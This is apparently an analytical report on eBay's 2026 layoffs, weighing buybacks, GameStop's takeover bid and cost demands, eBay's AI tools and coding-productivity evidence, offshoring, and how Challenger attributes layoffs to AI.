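On the October 2025 earnings call, Bernstein analyst Nikhil Devnani asked why eBay's margins weren't improving although revenue was growing. According to Barchart's *eBay's Q3 Earnings Call*, Alford answered that the company had chosen to spend more on product development to speed up eBay Live, shipping and vehicles. A year later, eBay was still spending heavily on growth, its GAAP margin was lower, and GameStop was pressing it to cut costs. Cutting jobs elsewhere lets eBay continue this spending with less damage to its margin.

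Buying Depop may have given eBay another, more ordinary reason to cut jobs. A company that buys another usually ends up with two finance departments, two legal teams and two sets of engineers doing similar work. The October cut came less than three months after the purchase closed, so some of the 1,000 jobs may be duplicates, but this is a guess.

Alford's explanation fits the accounts reasonably well, but a finance chief can describe any saving as paying for whichever spending investors like best. Her explanation would be more convincing if eBay named the teams it was shrinking and the ones it was expanding.

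eBay's next few quarterly reports will partly test whether the company is moving money around. If it is, spending on marketing and product development should keep growing while other costs shrink or stay flat. The 2024 cut is a reason for caution, because product development spending was back above its old level within a year.

### Buybacks and dividends

In the third quarter, eBay returned $827 million to its stockholders, $78 million more than its free cash flow, which is a good reason to doubt that it needed to cut jobs to fund its growth. It paid $138 million in dividends and spent the other $689 million on buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares so that each remaining share represents a larger part of the profit.

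eBay still plans to spend about $2 billion on buybacks in 2026. If it had reduced that by 10% to 15%, it would have freed $200 million to $300 million, as much as the 1,000 jobs might save in a year.

The comparison with free cash flow rests on a single quarter, which weakens it. In the first quarter, eBay had free cash flow of about $898 million and spent $625 million on buybacks and dividends. Over the two quarters together, it paid out about 88% of its free cash flow, leaving less than $200 million. eBay also spent $1.4 billion on Depop that year. It could afford both the payouts and the purchase because it had savings and investments to draw on.

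A defender of the cut could also point out that wages are a yearly cost, while eBay can decide each year how many shares to buy. Some buybacks only offset the shares a company gives employees as pay, but eBay's have also reduced its average share count, by about 4% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. That raises earnings per share even when total profit doesn't grow.

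Accounting probably matters more than either point. Wages count as an expense and buybacks don't, so cutting wages raises eBay's operating margin, while spending less on buybacks would not have changed it. eBay had enough cash to keep the 1,000 employees and still pay for Depop, eBay Live and its marketing, but it would have had to accept a lower margin or smaller payments to its stockholders.

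## GameStop's bid and its demand for lower costs

GameStop owns almost a tenth of eBay and has a lot to gain from a higher margin there. In May 2026 GameStop's chief executive, Ryan Cohen, offered to buy all of eBay for about $56 billion and promised to cut $2 billion from its yearly costs. eBay refused. Its announcement of its own job cut five months later raised the question of whether Cohen had pushed it into one.

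### The offer and the refusal

*Offer Letter* (Cohen, 2026) proposed on 3 May that GameStop pay $125 for each eBay share, half in cash and half in GameStop stock. eBay had not asked for the offer, which was non-binding, so GameStop could still withdraw. Cohen wanted to use eBay to compete with Amazon, according to *‘Neither credible or attractive’* (Chapman, 2026).

He described the price as 46% above eBay's close on 4 February, the day GameStop began building its position. eBay's shares had risen considerably since then, so the premium over the last close before the offer was about 20%, according to Reuters' *GameStop makes unsolicited offer to buy eBay for about $56 billion* (2026).

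The financing was unusual because GameStop was much smaller than eBay. PYMNTS's *GameStop Makes $55 Billion Bid to Acquire eBay* reported that eBay's market value was $46 billion, nearly four times GameStop's. The cash half of the offer was almost $28 billion. GameStop had about $9.4 billion in cash and liquid investments, and TD Securities, a Canadian investment bank, had written that it was "highly confident" of raising up to $20 billion more.

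That would just have covered the cash. But a letter of this kind gives a bank's opinion that it can find the money and does not commit the bank to lend any. Bloomberg's *GameStop Makes $56 Billion Bid for eBay, Four Times Its Size* (2026) called the letter initial and non-binding. For the other half, GameStop would have had to issue new shares worth more than twice its market value. eBay's stockholders would have owned roughly 70% of the combined company, which Cohen would run.

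On 12 May the board rejected the offer as "neither credible nor attractive". Doubts about financing made the offer less credible. It may have seemed unattractive because half the payment would have been stock in a much smaller company, and eBay was doing well without a buyer. According to 杨, eBay's revenue grew 17% in the first half of 2026.

### Where GameStop wanted to cut

GameStop's *Proposal to Acquire eBay Inc* (2026), the slides that went with the letter, divides the $2 billion among three departments. The reasons in the table come from the announcement in EcommerceBytes' *GameStop Bids for eBay*.

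| Department | Cost in 2025 | Proposed cut | Share cut | GameStop's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and marketing | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | 50% | Higher spending was not bringing in more users |
| Product development | $1.6 billion | $0.3 billion | 19% | Costs rose 11% in 2025, revenue only 8% |
| General and administrative | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion | 42% | The merged company could combine finance, HR and other offices |
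| Total | $5.2 billion | $2.0 billion | 38% | |

GameStop promised to do all this within twelve months of taking over. It expected eBay's operating margin to rise from 20.5% to between 38% and 40%, and its earnings per share from $4.26 to $7.79. It calculated the earnings figure by subtracting 17.5% for tax from the $2 billion, dividing the result by eBay's 468 million shares and adding the resulting $3.53 to the 2025 earnings per share.

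The calculation leaves out interest on the money GameStop would have borrowed. At an assumed rate of 7%, a $20 billion debt would cost $1.4 billion a year, or 70% of the promised saving. The calculation also assumes that eBay could halve its marketing without losing sales. To support this, GameStop argued that eBay had spent $2.4 billion on marketing in 2025 and gained only one million active buyers. But marketing also brings existing buyers back, and most of eBay's recent growth had come from higher spending per buyer.

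The slides don't include a number of job cuts. Much of a marketing budget usually goes to advertising, so eBay could halve it without halving the staff. Saving $800 million in the other two departments would probably have eliminated more jobs. If all of it came from cutting jobs that cost eBay $200,000 to $300,000 each a year, about 2,700 to 4,000 people would have lost their jobs. The actual number would be somewhat lower, since these departments also pay for things like lawyers and software.

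Cohen pointed to his record at GameStop as evidence that he could cut eBay's costs. GameStop had reduced its selling and administrative costs by 47% since 2021 and turned a $381 million loss into a $418 million profit. Fortune (2026) reported that mass layoffs had reduced its salaried staff from 11,000 in 2023 to 6,500 in 2025. GameStop was also closing shops nationwide, which probably accounts for part of the saving. eBay could not save money this way because it has no chain of shops.

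### Cohen on eBay's staff, and on AI

Two days after the offer, Cohen said on the technology talk show TBPN that eBay had 11,500 employees and "it doesn't make sense". He said he could run the business from his house. In TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), he argued that large teams slow a company down and that small ones keep it working like a startup.

The hosts asked Cohen whether Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter had inspired him. He called it a good example because Twitter's engineering teams were now much smaller and, in his view, innovating faster. He thought most marketing spending made no money and that marketing staff defended it to protect their jobs. He never said how many people eBay needed, and the remark about his house is hard to treat as an estimate.

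Cohen did not give AI as a reason for any of this, and his letter and slides don't mention it. On TBPN, it came up only because the hosts asked about it. They first asked whether large language models would help eBay by making unusual items easier to find, and Cohen replied that eBay's business model was more certain than that of most technology companies. When they asked how eBay used AI internally, he said it had made product descriptions easier to write and was doing "the super easy stuff".

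He made an older argument, that eBay had too many managers and advertisements and too little urgency. He did not argue that eBay needed fewer people because AI could now do their work, although that would have been a fashionable thing to tell investors in May 2026. So even if GameStop's pressure did cause the October cut, that would not make it an AI layoff.

### GameStop's stake after the refusal

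In May GameStop had a 5% "economic stake" in eBay, partly through derivatives, contracts that rise and fall in value with eBay's shares. By 17 July it owned 43.4 million actual shares, or 9.8% of the company, according to Herbsty-Bayliss and Rooprai (2026). It had bought 3.5 million of them in June for about $381 million. It received another 39 million by settling pairs of options that together behave much like a share. Unlike the options, the shares carry votes.

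The June purchases work out at about $109 a share. If investors had expected the takeover to go through, eBay's price would probably have been closer to $125. Even without a takeover, GameStop now stood to gain or lose a lot from changes in eBay's share price. At $109 a share, its stake was worth about $4.7 billion, and a 10% rise would have increased the stake's value by more than GameStop earned in its last financial year.

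Then the pressure seemed to ease. On 10 August, Reuters' *GameStop weighing withdrawal of eBay bid, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that Cohen was considering dropping the bid in favour of a partnership or joint venture. eBay would use GameStop's roughly 1,600 American shops, and GameStop would ask for seats on eBay's board. eBay's shares fell 2.2% in early trading, which suggests that some investors had still hoped for a deal.

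Morton (2026) reports in *How eBay Could Still Profit From The $100 Million GameStop Auction* that Cohen's campaign stayed fairly quiet through the autumn. She puts GameStop's stake in early December at about 9.88%. The increase since July is so small that eBay's buybacks could account for it.

The dispute became public again on 2 December, when GameStop put a collection of video game memorabilia from the magazine *Game Informer* up for auction on eBay. Bidding stopped at $100 million because the site would not accept higher bids, and Cohen published a mock letter rejecting the limit as "neither credible nor attractive". eBay took the auction down (MacDonald, 2026, *eBay shuts down GameStop's $100 million auction of the Game Informer Vault*), citing an unspecified policy violation.

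The episode had nothing to do with eBay's staff, but GameStop filed Cohen's posts about it with the SEC as communications about the proposed acquisition, so the bid was formally still open. Iannone repeated the board's position in several interviews that week.

### How a refused bid can still lead to job cuts

When eBay's board refused $125 a share, it implied that stockholders would do better without the offer. Cohen, meanwhile, was saying publicly that eBay could earn $7.79 a share instead of $4.26. If eBay's profits then disappointed, stockholders could reasonably ask why they had not been allowed to sell.

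Cohen said at the outset that he was prepared to take the offer directly to stockholders and to run a proxy fight, in which an investor asks other stockholders to elect its candidates to the board. After eBay rejected the offer, he said that "we'd be getting rid of the board" if a deal went through, according to IBTimes UK's *Ryan Cohen Slams eBay as 'Run by Losers' After $56B Bid Rejection*. The directors therefore risked losing their seats. GameStop held almost 10% of the shares, which would give it a sizeable block in any vote.

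Cutting jobs is one of the quicker ways for a board to respond. Management can decide on it alone, whereas faster sales growth depends on buyers and sellers. Job cuts also weaken the bidder's case, because GameStop can't promise stockholders a saving that eBay has already made. The board can take this step without agreeing with Cohen or speaking to him.

### Did the pressure cause the October cut?

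The timing is the main reason to think so. eBay announced the cut less than six months after the offer and three months after GameStop disclosed its larger stake. The time of year was also unusual for eBay, which had made its previous three cuts in January or February, when many companies set their budgets. A contest for board seats would most likely come at eBay's annual meeting in 2027, and eBay expects to have largely finished the cuts by March. But by October Cohen's campaign had been quiet for a few weeks, and eBay had recently taken on Depop's staff, which could explain the unusual date equally well.

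The two companies' targets also overlap broadly. Cohen said eBay had too many employees, and eBay then reduced their number. A closer comparison isn't possible because eBay has not named the departments affected in October. In February it had cut jobs in engineering and finance, two of the three departments on GameStop's list, but GameStop published the list more than two months later. Both companies may simply have noticed the same rising costs in the same accounts.

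eBay's earlier cuts are a good reason for doubt. It made the 2023 and 2024 cuts with no bid from GameStop in sight, and the second of them was about as large as October's. The February 2026 cut is slightly less clear. GameStop had started building its position on 4 February, three weeks before eBay announced that round. But it did not reveal its stake until May, and there is no sign that eBay knew about it.

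These cuts show that eBay did not need a hostile bidder to reduce its staff, but the bid may still have affected the second round of 2026. eBay had never before made two cuts within eight months during this run.

eBay has made no public link between the October cut and GameStop. This is weak evidence either way, since a board that had called Cohen's offer not credible would hardly want to credit him with its next decision.

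eBay's marketing spending is more informative. Marketing was by far GameStop's largest target for cuts, and Cohen wanted to reduce it to $1.2 billion a year. eBay instead raised its marketing spending to the equivalent of about $3 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, well above the 2025 level.

The October cut is also small compared with what he demanded. If 1,000 jobs cost roughly $200 million to $300 million a year, the cut would save 10% to 15% of the $2 billion. Adding the 800 jobs cut in February raises this to between 18% and 27%. If eBay kept all of October's savings as profit, its operating margin would rise by two or three percentage points, compared with the roughly 18 that GameStop promised.

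eBay doesn't intend to keep them all, and it has not said how much it expects to save. A board trying to win over stockholders before a vote would normally want them to know. Still, investors who compare eBay's margin with Cohen's target will notice if it keeps falling, and the job cuts help to protect it.

GameStop's pressure may therefore have brought the cut forward or made it somewhat larger. This is a plausible guess about how boards behave, but no eBay document or statement directly supports it. If Cohen runs a proxy fight, both sides will have to file their campaign material with the SEC, and eBay may have a reason to present the job cuts as proof that it can control costs without him.

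## How eBay uses AI and whether AI replaced the work

eBay's public explanations for the 2026 cuts did not rest on AI, and neither did Cohen's case for deeper ones. But a company can cut jobs because of AI without saying so, and eBay uses the technology in many parts of its business. The most direct link would be substitution, in which AI does work that employees did, so that the company needs fewer of them. How likely that is depends on whose work each tool does.

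| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Whose work it saves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magical Listing | Photos of an item | Title, category, item details, suggested price | Sellers |
| Card scanning | One photo of a trading card | The exact card, its past prices, how many graded copies exist | Collectors and sellers |
| Agentic search | A request in everyday language | Results that the buyer can narrow down by replying | Buyers |
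| Marketing tools | A campaign or a customer to reach | Email subject lines, images, adverts | eBay's marketing staff |
| GitHub Copilot | Code and comments a developer has written | Suggested code and tests | eBay's engineers |
| eBayCoder | eBay's existing code | Updated or new code in eBay's own style | eBay's engineers |
| Internal GPT | An employee's question | An answer drawn from company documents | Engineers and the colleagues they would have asked |

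### Tools for sellers and buyers

eBay introduced Magical Listing in 2023. In the early version a seller uploaded a photo, and AI wrote the description and recommended a price and shipping cost, as Kell (2024) described in *How eBay uses generative AI*. The seller had the final say. In the version that eBay began rolling out in late 2025, the phone also tells the seller which photos to take, and AI agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own) fill in the rest of the listing.

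eBay made this version the default for new and returning sellers in its US apps. Average listing time then fell by more than a quarter and the rate of new listings rose by more than half, according to The Motley Fool's *eBay (EBAY) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On its April earnings call, eBay (2026) said that sellers had created roughly 500 million listings with its AI tools. It had also begun extending the new version to Germany, where early tests against a comparison group pointed to similar gains.

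The tool saves time for sellers, who have always written their own listings, so eBay had no department of listing writers to cut. It may create more work for eBay's staff, since more listings bring more questions, disputes and items to authenticate.

AI tools also need engineers to maintain them. In 2024, eBay introduced one for listing many items at once. More than two years later, the company was still dealing with problems in the tool and upgrading its photo recognition (Morton, 2026, *eBay Winter 2026 Seller Check-In*).

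Card scanning saves collectors from looking up cards by hand. eBay trained the models behind it on more than 40 million card samples, and users had made over 30 million scans by April.

eBay began offering agentic search to a small share of US mobile users in December 2025. Buyers can ask for something in ordinary words and then refine the results in a conversation. A small model first identifies what the buyer wants, which helps keep answers fast and computing costs low.

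eBay reported about 50% more search activity and a double-digit percentage rise in purchasing in sessions where buyers used the AI to refine a search. Those figures may overstate the tool's effect, because people who refine a search are probably more interested in buying to begin with. Search on eBay was already automatic, so improving it doesn't replace an employee.

### Limits on outside shopping agents

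eBay wants shoppers to use its own AI but restricts what other companies' AI can do on its site. In autumn 2025 it added "buy for me" agents to its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors where they may go, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. It then changed its user agreement to ban them explicitly. The new terms took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026, as Morton (2026) noted in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*.

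The ban covers agents that use large language models to place orders without human review. It shuts out agents from companies such as Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, but eBay can give permission to others. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models* names OpenAI as one company with permission. eBay was a launch partner for OpenAI's Operator agent in early 2025, and a year later it joined a trial of OpenAI's advertising.

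An outside agent could buy an item without its user seeing eBay's pages. That would threaten eBay's advertising revenue, which was $581 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about 19% of total revenue. *eBay CEO Jamie Iannone’s playbook embraces Gen Z and a cautious approach* (Brady, 2026), a Fortune interview from August, mentions the disruption such agents could bring to marketplaces as a possible reason for the ban.

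The threat from AI shopping agents is small so far. Iannone said in February that AI platforms sent eBay very little traffic, although visitors who came that way were more likely to buy. It is hard to blame the job cuts on business already lost to these agents, especially as eBay's sales were growing by about 15% a year.

### Marketing, customer service and fraud checks

Outside engineering, marketing is the clearest case of AI doing work that eBay would otherwise give to staff or an agency. The company began using generative AI to personalise its US marketing emails in late 2024. Retail Dive (2025) reported that Iannone credited this with a 40% rise in "quality visits", and eBay was soon sending millions of these emails a week. In April 2026 he said that AI could produce advertising material at "incredibly low cost", and that AI-generated subject lines and images raised engagement by around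 40% in some tests.

These percentages measure how customers responded, not the hours of work eBay saved. Much of this work is new, because no marketing team could have written millions of personal emails a week by hand. Some copywriters and designers may still have lost work to the tools, but eBay has not given a number.

Much less is public about customer service, where AI typically reads a customer's question and drafts or sends a reply. eBay's technology chief, Mazen Rawashdeh, told Kell in 2024 that improving customer service was one of his priorities for generative AI. But eBay's customer support costs rose by $37 million in 2025, which doesn't suggest that AI had replaced many people there by then. AI may also mostly replace contractors, whose jobs would not be among the roughly 1,800 eBay cut in 2026 because that figure covers only its own employees.

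Fraud checks have long relied on software. The software usually scores the risk of an account or payment from its details, and staff review the doubtful cases. eBay told investors in February that "improved risk modeling" had helped its sales in 2025, but it did not say how much of that improvement came from AI or whether fewer people now review cases. Its losses from fraud, refunds and similar items rose by 70% in the first quarter of 2026. eBay attributed this to new shipping programmes and improvements for customers, so the increase is little evidence of how well its fraud models work.

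### Coding assistants

At eBay, AI most clearly affects the work of engineers. Launch Consulting's *Navigating Abroad Season 5, Episode 6*, an interview with eBay's Senthil Padmanabhan, puts their number at over 4,000, about a third of the company's staff.

eBay tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, on 300 developers in the summer of 2023. Half of them used it and the other half, with similar tasks and abilities, worked without it. Padmanabhan, in *Cutting Through the Noise*, gives the results after a two-week settling-in period:

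- Developers accepted 27% of Copilot's suggestions, and its code was about 60% accurate.
- The time from opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) to merging it into the main code was 17% shorter.
- The "lead time" for a change, which is roughly the time from writing code to putting it into use, was 12% shorter.
- An automatic check found no difference in code quality between the two groups.

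eBay then gave Copilot to all its developers. But a change that goes live 12% sooner is not the same as an engineer who produces 12% more, because much of the lead time is waiting. Padmanabhan himself warns that no single measure of developer productivity is reliable.

Copilot could take in only a limited amount of code at once, which was a problem because eBay has so much software. eBay therefore trained an open model, Code Llama, on more than 250 million lines of its own code and called the result eBayCoder. It helps engineers with tedious, time-consuming maintenance, such as moving old applications to newer versions of the software they run on.

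The third tool answers employees' questions. It searches eBay's internal documents for the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to a language model, with an instruction to answer only from them. Padmanabhan compares it to the long-serving colleague people go to when they don't know whom to ask. It can make meetings unnecessary, but it sometimes gives nonsensical answers.

All of this describes eBay's tools in 2023 and 2024, before coding agents could take on whole tasks. *Innovative AI work but diminishing office perks* (2026), an anonymous Glassdoor review from May, gives one hint of how far things have gone since. In it, a software engineer wrote that eBay wanted AI to generate 80% of its code but had given no clear guidance on how to get there. The engineer also said that some teams were overworked because recent layoffs had shrunk them, though nobody has confirmed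 either claim.

### What executives said about productivity

In August 2024 Rawashdeh predicted that AI would make eBay's developers 15% to 20% more productive within two years. Those two years are over, and eBay does not appear to have published a figure showing whether he was right.

The company's public statements on the subject since then have been general. On the earnings call for the second quarter of 2025, Iannone promised more investment in AI for both employee productivity and customers, Retail Dive reported. On a call on 18 February 2026, eight days before eBay announced its first cut of the year, he spoke at length about AI as a way to improve listing and search. Alford said on the same call that eBay would look for "operational efficiencies" but did not tie them to AI.

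On 29 April 2026, between the two rounds of cuts, Piper Sandler analyst Tom Champion asked Alford how she was thinking about headcount growth that year "as you incorporate efficiencies from AI". Iannone answered first and described the same people producing more, saying that AI was giving eBay's teams leverage "so we can innovate more on behalf of our seller community".

Alford was asked about jobs and AI together. She said eBay was investing significantly in AI staff and technology while looking for savings elsewhere, and summed up the approach as "drive efficiency to create capacity to grow these very strategic initiatives". She gave no headcount forecast, but her answer was compatible with cuts. She did not say that AI was the source of the efficiency, which could equally come from removing managers or moving work abroad.

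Iannone's interview with Brady appeared in August 2026, just as Rawashdeh's two years ended. It covers what AI does for sellers, who list 50% more items with Magical Listing, but not what it does for eBay's own staff.

This silence is at most weak evidence that AI played no part. Rawashdeh told Kell that AI made some of his colleagues nervous, and that he talked to developers less about efficiency gains and more about their careers. Such worries give eBay a reason not to connect AI with layoffs. But eBay also has a reason to tell investors about a large productivity gain if it can prove one, particularly with GameStop accusing it of being overstaffed.

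### How many engineers a productivity gain could replace

If Rawashdeh's forecast came true and each engineer produced 15% more, eBay could get the same output with 13% fewer engineers (1 ÷ 1.15, or about 87% of the current number). With a 20% gain, it would need 17% fewer.

That holds only if eBay wants the same amount of software as before. If it wants more, the number of engineers it needs is the old number × (1 + growth in demand) ÷ (1 + growth in productivity). The table applies this formula to 4,000 engineers.

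| Growth in demand for software | Change if productivity rises 15% | Change if productivity rises 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −522 | −667 |
| 10% | −174 | −333 |
| 15% | 0 | −167 |
| 20% | +174 | 0 |
| 30% | +522 | +333 |

If eBay spread its two 2026 cuts evenly across the company, about 585 of the 1,800 jobs were engineers' jobs. That number is within the range in the top row, but the match means little because eBay has not said how many engineers it cut.

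eBay's demand for software was probably growing. In the year before the October cut, the company expanded live shopping to new countries, rebuilt its listing tool, added agentic search and bought Depop. Higher output per engineer also makes each new feature cheaper, which may lead a company to build more of them.

eBay has already been through one large rise in engineering productivity. An internal overhaul doubled it, according to Randy Shoup, the company's chief architect from 2020 to 2022, whose account Morton relates in *eBay Doubled Engineering Productivity*. eBay had about 5,000 engineers in 2020. Had it wanted only the same output, 2,500 would have been enough, yet it still had more than 4,000 well after Shoup left. The overhaul may not have reached every team, and the two headcounts may not cover quite the same jobs. Still, a gain several times larger than the one Rawashdeh predicted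 did not halve the engineering staff.

### More code does not mean as much more software

Rawashdeh made his forecast when AI mostly completed lines of code, and the tools have improved a lot since. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much more programmers produce with successive generations of AI tools, from lines of code to finished releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's data to see when each one started using an AI tool. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to these tools.

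The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The second column shows the tools' combined effect. The third is a simple calculation of how many fewer developers would be needed to produce the same amount by that measure.

| Measure | Output after adopting AI | Fewer developers for the same output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
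| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

A manager who counted commits would conclude that AI could replace almost two thirds of the programmers, but less than a quarter if they counted finished releases. The estimates differ because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready, and AI has sped up those steps much less than writing the code.

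Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This number describes how easily one can stand in for the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version with two equally important stages, writing and review, the formula is:

output = (½ × writing⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the writing raises output to 1.21. Even unlimited writing raises it only to 1.26, because the same people are still doing the same amount of review. (The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, and the full model has more stages.)

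The researchers also checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch.

The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which is mainly what eBay's engineers write. The developers in the study also chose to adopt the tools, and the matching may not remove every difference between them and the other developers. Even so, the study gives a reason to treat eBay's reported target of 80% AI-written code with caution. Reaching that target would not mean that eBay could do without many of its engineers, let alone 80% of them.

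### Did AI take over the work?

The case that AI replaced workers is strongest for engineers. They lost jobs in February, AI does part of their work, and the tools were much better in 2026 than when eBay first tested them. If 4,000 engineers could make 30% more releases, a company that didn't need the extra software could manage with about 900 fewer engineers. Alford's April answer also shows that eBay was looking for efficiencies while it adopted these tools.

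eBay's accounts suggest that AI had not let it get by with far fewer engineers, at least up to the spring. Headcount grew by about 800 in 2025, the year in which Iannone promised to invest in AI for employee productivity. Spending on product development rose 11% that year and another 15% in the first quarter of 2026. It would more likely have flattened or fallen if eBay had needed far fewer engineers. But it could have risen anyway if eBay was paying more for AI tools or scarce AI specialists, and the first-quarter figures cover only about a month after the February cut.

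The evidence that AI replaced the work is even weaker for the payments and finance staff who also lost jobs in February. AI can do some of that work, but eBay has said far less about using it there than in engineering. If the Glassdoor reviewer is right about overworked teams, people still had to do some of their departed colleagues' work, but one anonymous review isn't enough to establish that.

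eBay probably cut some engineering and marketing jobs because AI now does part of the work. It would be odd if tools this widely used had saved no labour, but there is no good basis for estimating how many of the cuts they explain.

### Did the job cuts pay for AI?

AI could also lead to job cuts if eBay dismissed people so that it could spend their wages on AI. This could happen even if the AI didn't do their work or didn't work well.

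Alford came closest to describing this in April, when she listed AI staff and technology among eBay's investments and said savings elsewhere made room for such investment. In October she linked the second cut to eBay's growth priorities, which had included AI a few weeks earlier.

On the April call, Nikhil Devnani of Bernstein asked whether eBay's AI products would raise its costs and whether productivity gains would offset the increase. Alford did not give a cost. eBay's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, had just risen by one percentage point to 74.6%, partly because of an accounting change for British shipping and cheaper payment processing. Still, a large bill for running AI would normally push the margin down.

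eBay's capital spending fell in the first quarter, when it was 2.3% of revenue. The company still expected it to reach 4% to 5% of revenue for the full year, so it must have planned to spend considerably more in the following months. Some of that may be for AI equipment. eBay has bought AI hardware from Nvidia, and Rawashdeh said he generally preferred to build systems in-house.

Reallocation fits what eBay's executives have said better than substitution does, though AI was only one of the priorities they named.

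### Did eBay want people with different skills?

A company that reorganises around AI may dismiss some employees and hire others with different skills. Its headcount could stay the same even though some employees lost their jobs because of AI.

eBay shows some signs of this. It said in February that it would keep hiring in key areas, and Alford talked in April about investing in AI talent. Rawashdeh told Kell that generative AI could raise the skills of junior and mid-level programmers faster than was possible before. If so, eBay might need fewer senior engineers to guide them, which would fit the high severance cost per job in October. But it could just as well keep its senior engineers to review what AI writes and hire fewer juniors.

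The same remark also counts against the idea that AI skills were behind the cuts. If the tools help existing staff learn quickly, eBay has less reason to replace them. The company has not published which skills it was losing or looking for, and many reorganisations unrelated to AI also involve hiring in one area and firing in another. Showing that AI skills were behind the cuts would require comparing the jobs eBay closed with those it advertised afterwards.

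### Offshoring as a rival explanation

Offshoring could produce much the same pattern of cuts as AI, because engineering and finance jobs are among those AI affects most and also among the easiest to move to another country. Offshoring gives the job to someone paid less, whereas AI substitution eliminates it.

For the February cuts, the evidence for offshoring is more direct than the evidence for AI. Employees reported offshoring, and work was transferred from Israel to India. No laid-off employee has been quoted as saying AI took over their job. There is little evidence either way for October.

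AI can also help eBay move a job abroad without doing the job itself. For example, an internal tool that answers questions about eBay's systems makes it easier for a new engineer in India to take over from an experienced one in San Jose. A count of "AI layoffs" could reasonably include or exclude that job cut.

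## How layoffs are attributed to AI

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that the employer, or someone counting layoffs, attributes at least partly to AI. The label may come from a chief executive's letter, a headline or a database entry. There is no common test, so the same cut can be counted as an AI layoff in one tally and as ordinary restructuring in another.

### The Challenger count

Most American figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm has tracked layoffs since the early 1990s, according to Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025). It has counted AI as a separate reason for layoffs since 2023.

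Each month Challenger gathers job cuts announced by US-based employers, using mass-layoff data from state labour departments, and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that publishes notes on economic statistics, warns that the count does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. CME Group explains elsewhere that an announced cut can also mean closing a vacant post or dropping a plan to hire, and some announced cuts never happen.

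The AI figure therefore measures what employers say about their plans. Challenger does not check whether software has taken over anyone's work.

The firm's totals for October and November 2026 come from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), and the AI figures for those months come from International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). The October 2025 row, included for comparison, comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025).

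| Period | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

(The April and May figures are from CME Group's notes.)

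The monthly figure for job cuts attributed to AI varies too much for any single month to be representative. April, May and November together account for 57% of these cuts in the first eleven months of 2026.

A single announcement may explain most of the November jump. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said that month it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. It plans to do this through automation, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had the most cuts of any state, with 15,790, up from 1,380.

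Based on those numbers, Challenger appears to have counted a large part of the planned cuts in one month, although the company will take about four years to make them. If Challenger also attributed those cuts to AI, one employer could account for more than half of November's AI total.

### Technology layoffs and AI layoffs

Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026. That was 26% of all announced cuts, down from 28% at the end of October. No other industry announced as many, which helps explain why people treat "tech layoffs" and "AI layoffs" as much the same thing.

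Technology companies announced only 6,949 job cuts in November, so at least 14,000 of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI that month must have come from other industries. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too.

For the year, subtracting those 14,000 cuts from the 142,393 attributed to AI leaves about 128,000 that could have been in technology. Assuming Challenger files each cut under only one reason, at least 50,000 of the industry's 178,450 cuts must have had some other stated reason. A technology company that cut jobs may well not have mentioned AI.

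The AI category can also include both jobs that AI replaces and jobs cut to move their funding to AI, without separating the two. Andy Challenger said of the April figures that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is", according to CME Group (2026).

### How Challenger may have classed eBay

eBay's October cut is small beside Challenger's monthly total but large beside its AI total. About 1,000 jobs would be 2% of all the cuts announced that month and 79% of the 1,265 attributed to AI.

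Challenger could therefore have put eBay under AI only if nearly every other employer in the country had given a different reason. An AI classification is more plausible if Challenger counted only eBay's American jobs. If the cut fell evenly across the company, that would be about 590 jobs, or just under half of the AI total. But Challenger normally uses the reason the employer gives, and eBay did not publicly give AI as one, so Challenger more likely filed the cut under restructuring or cost-cutting.

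Less information is available about the February round. Employers announced 48,307 cuts that month, 11,039 of them in technology, according to Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High* (2025), a page that also carries later news. eBay's 800 jobs would be about 7% of the technology figure if Challenger counted them all there, but it could have classed eBay as a retailer instead.

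### Layoff trackers and surveys

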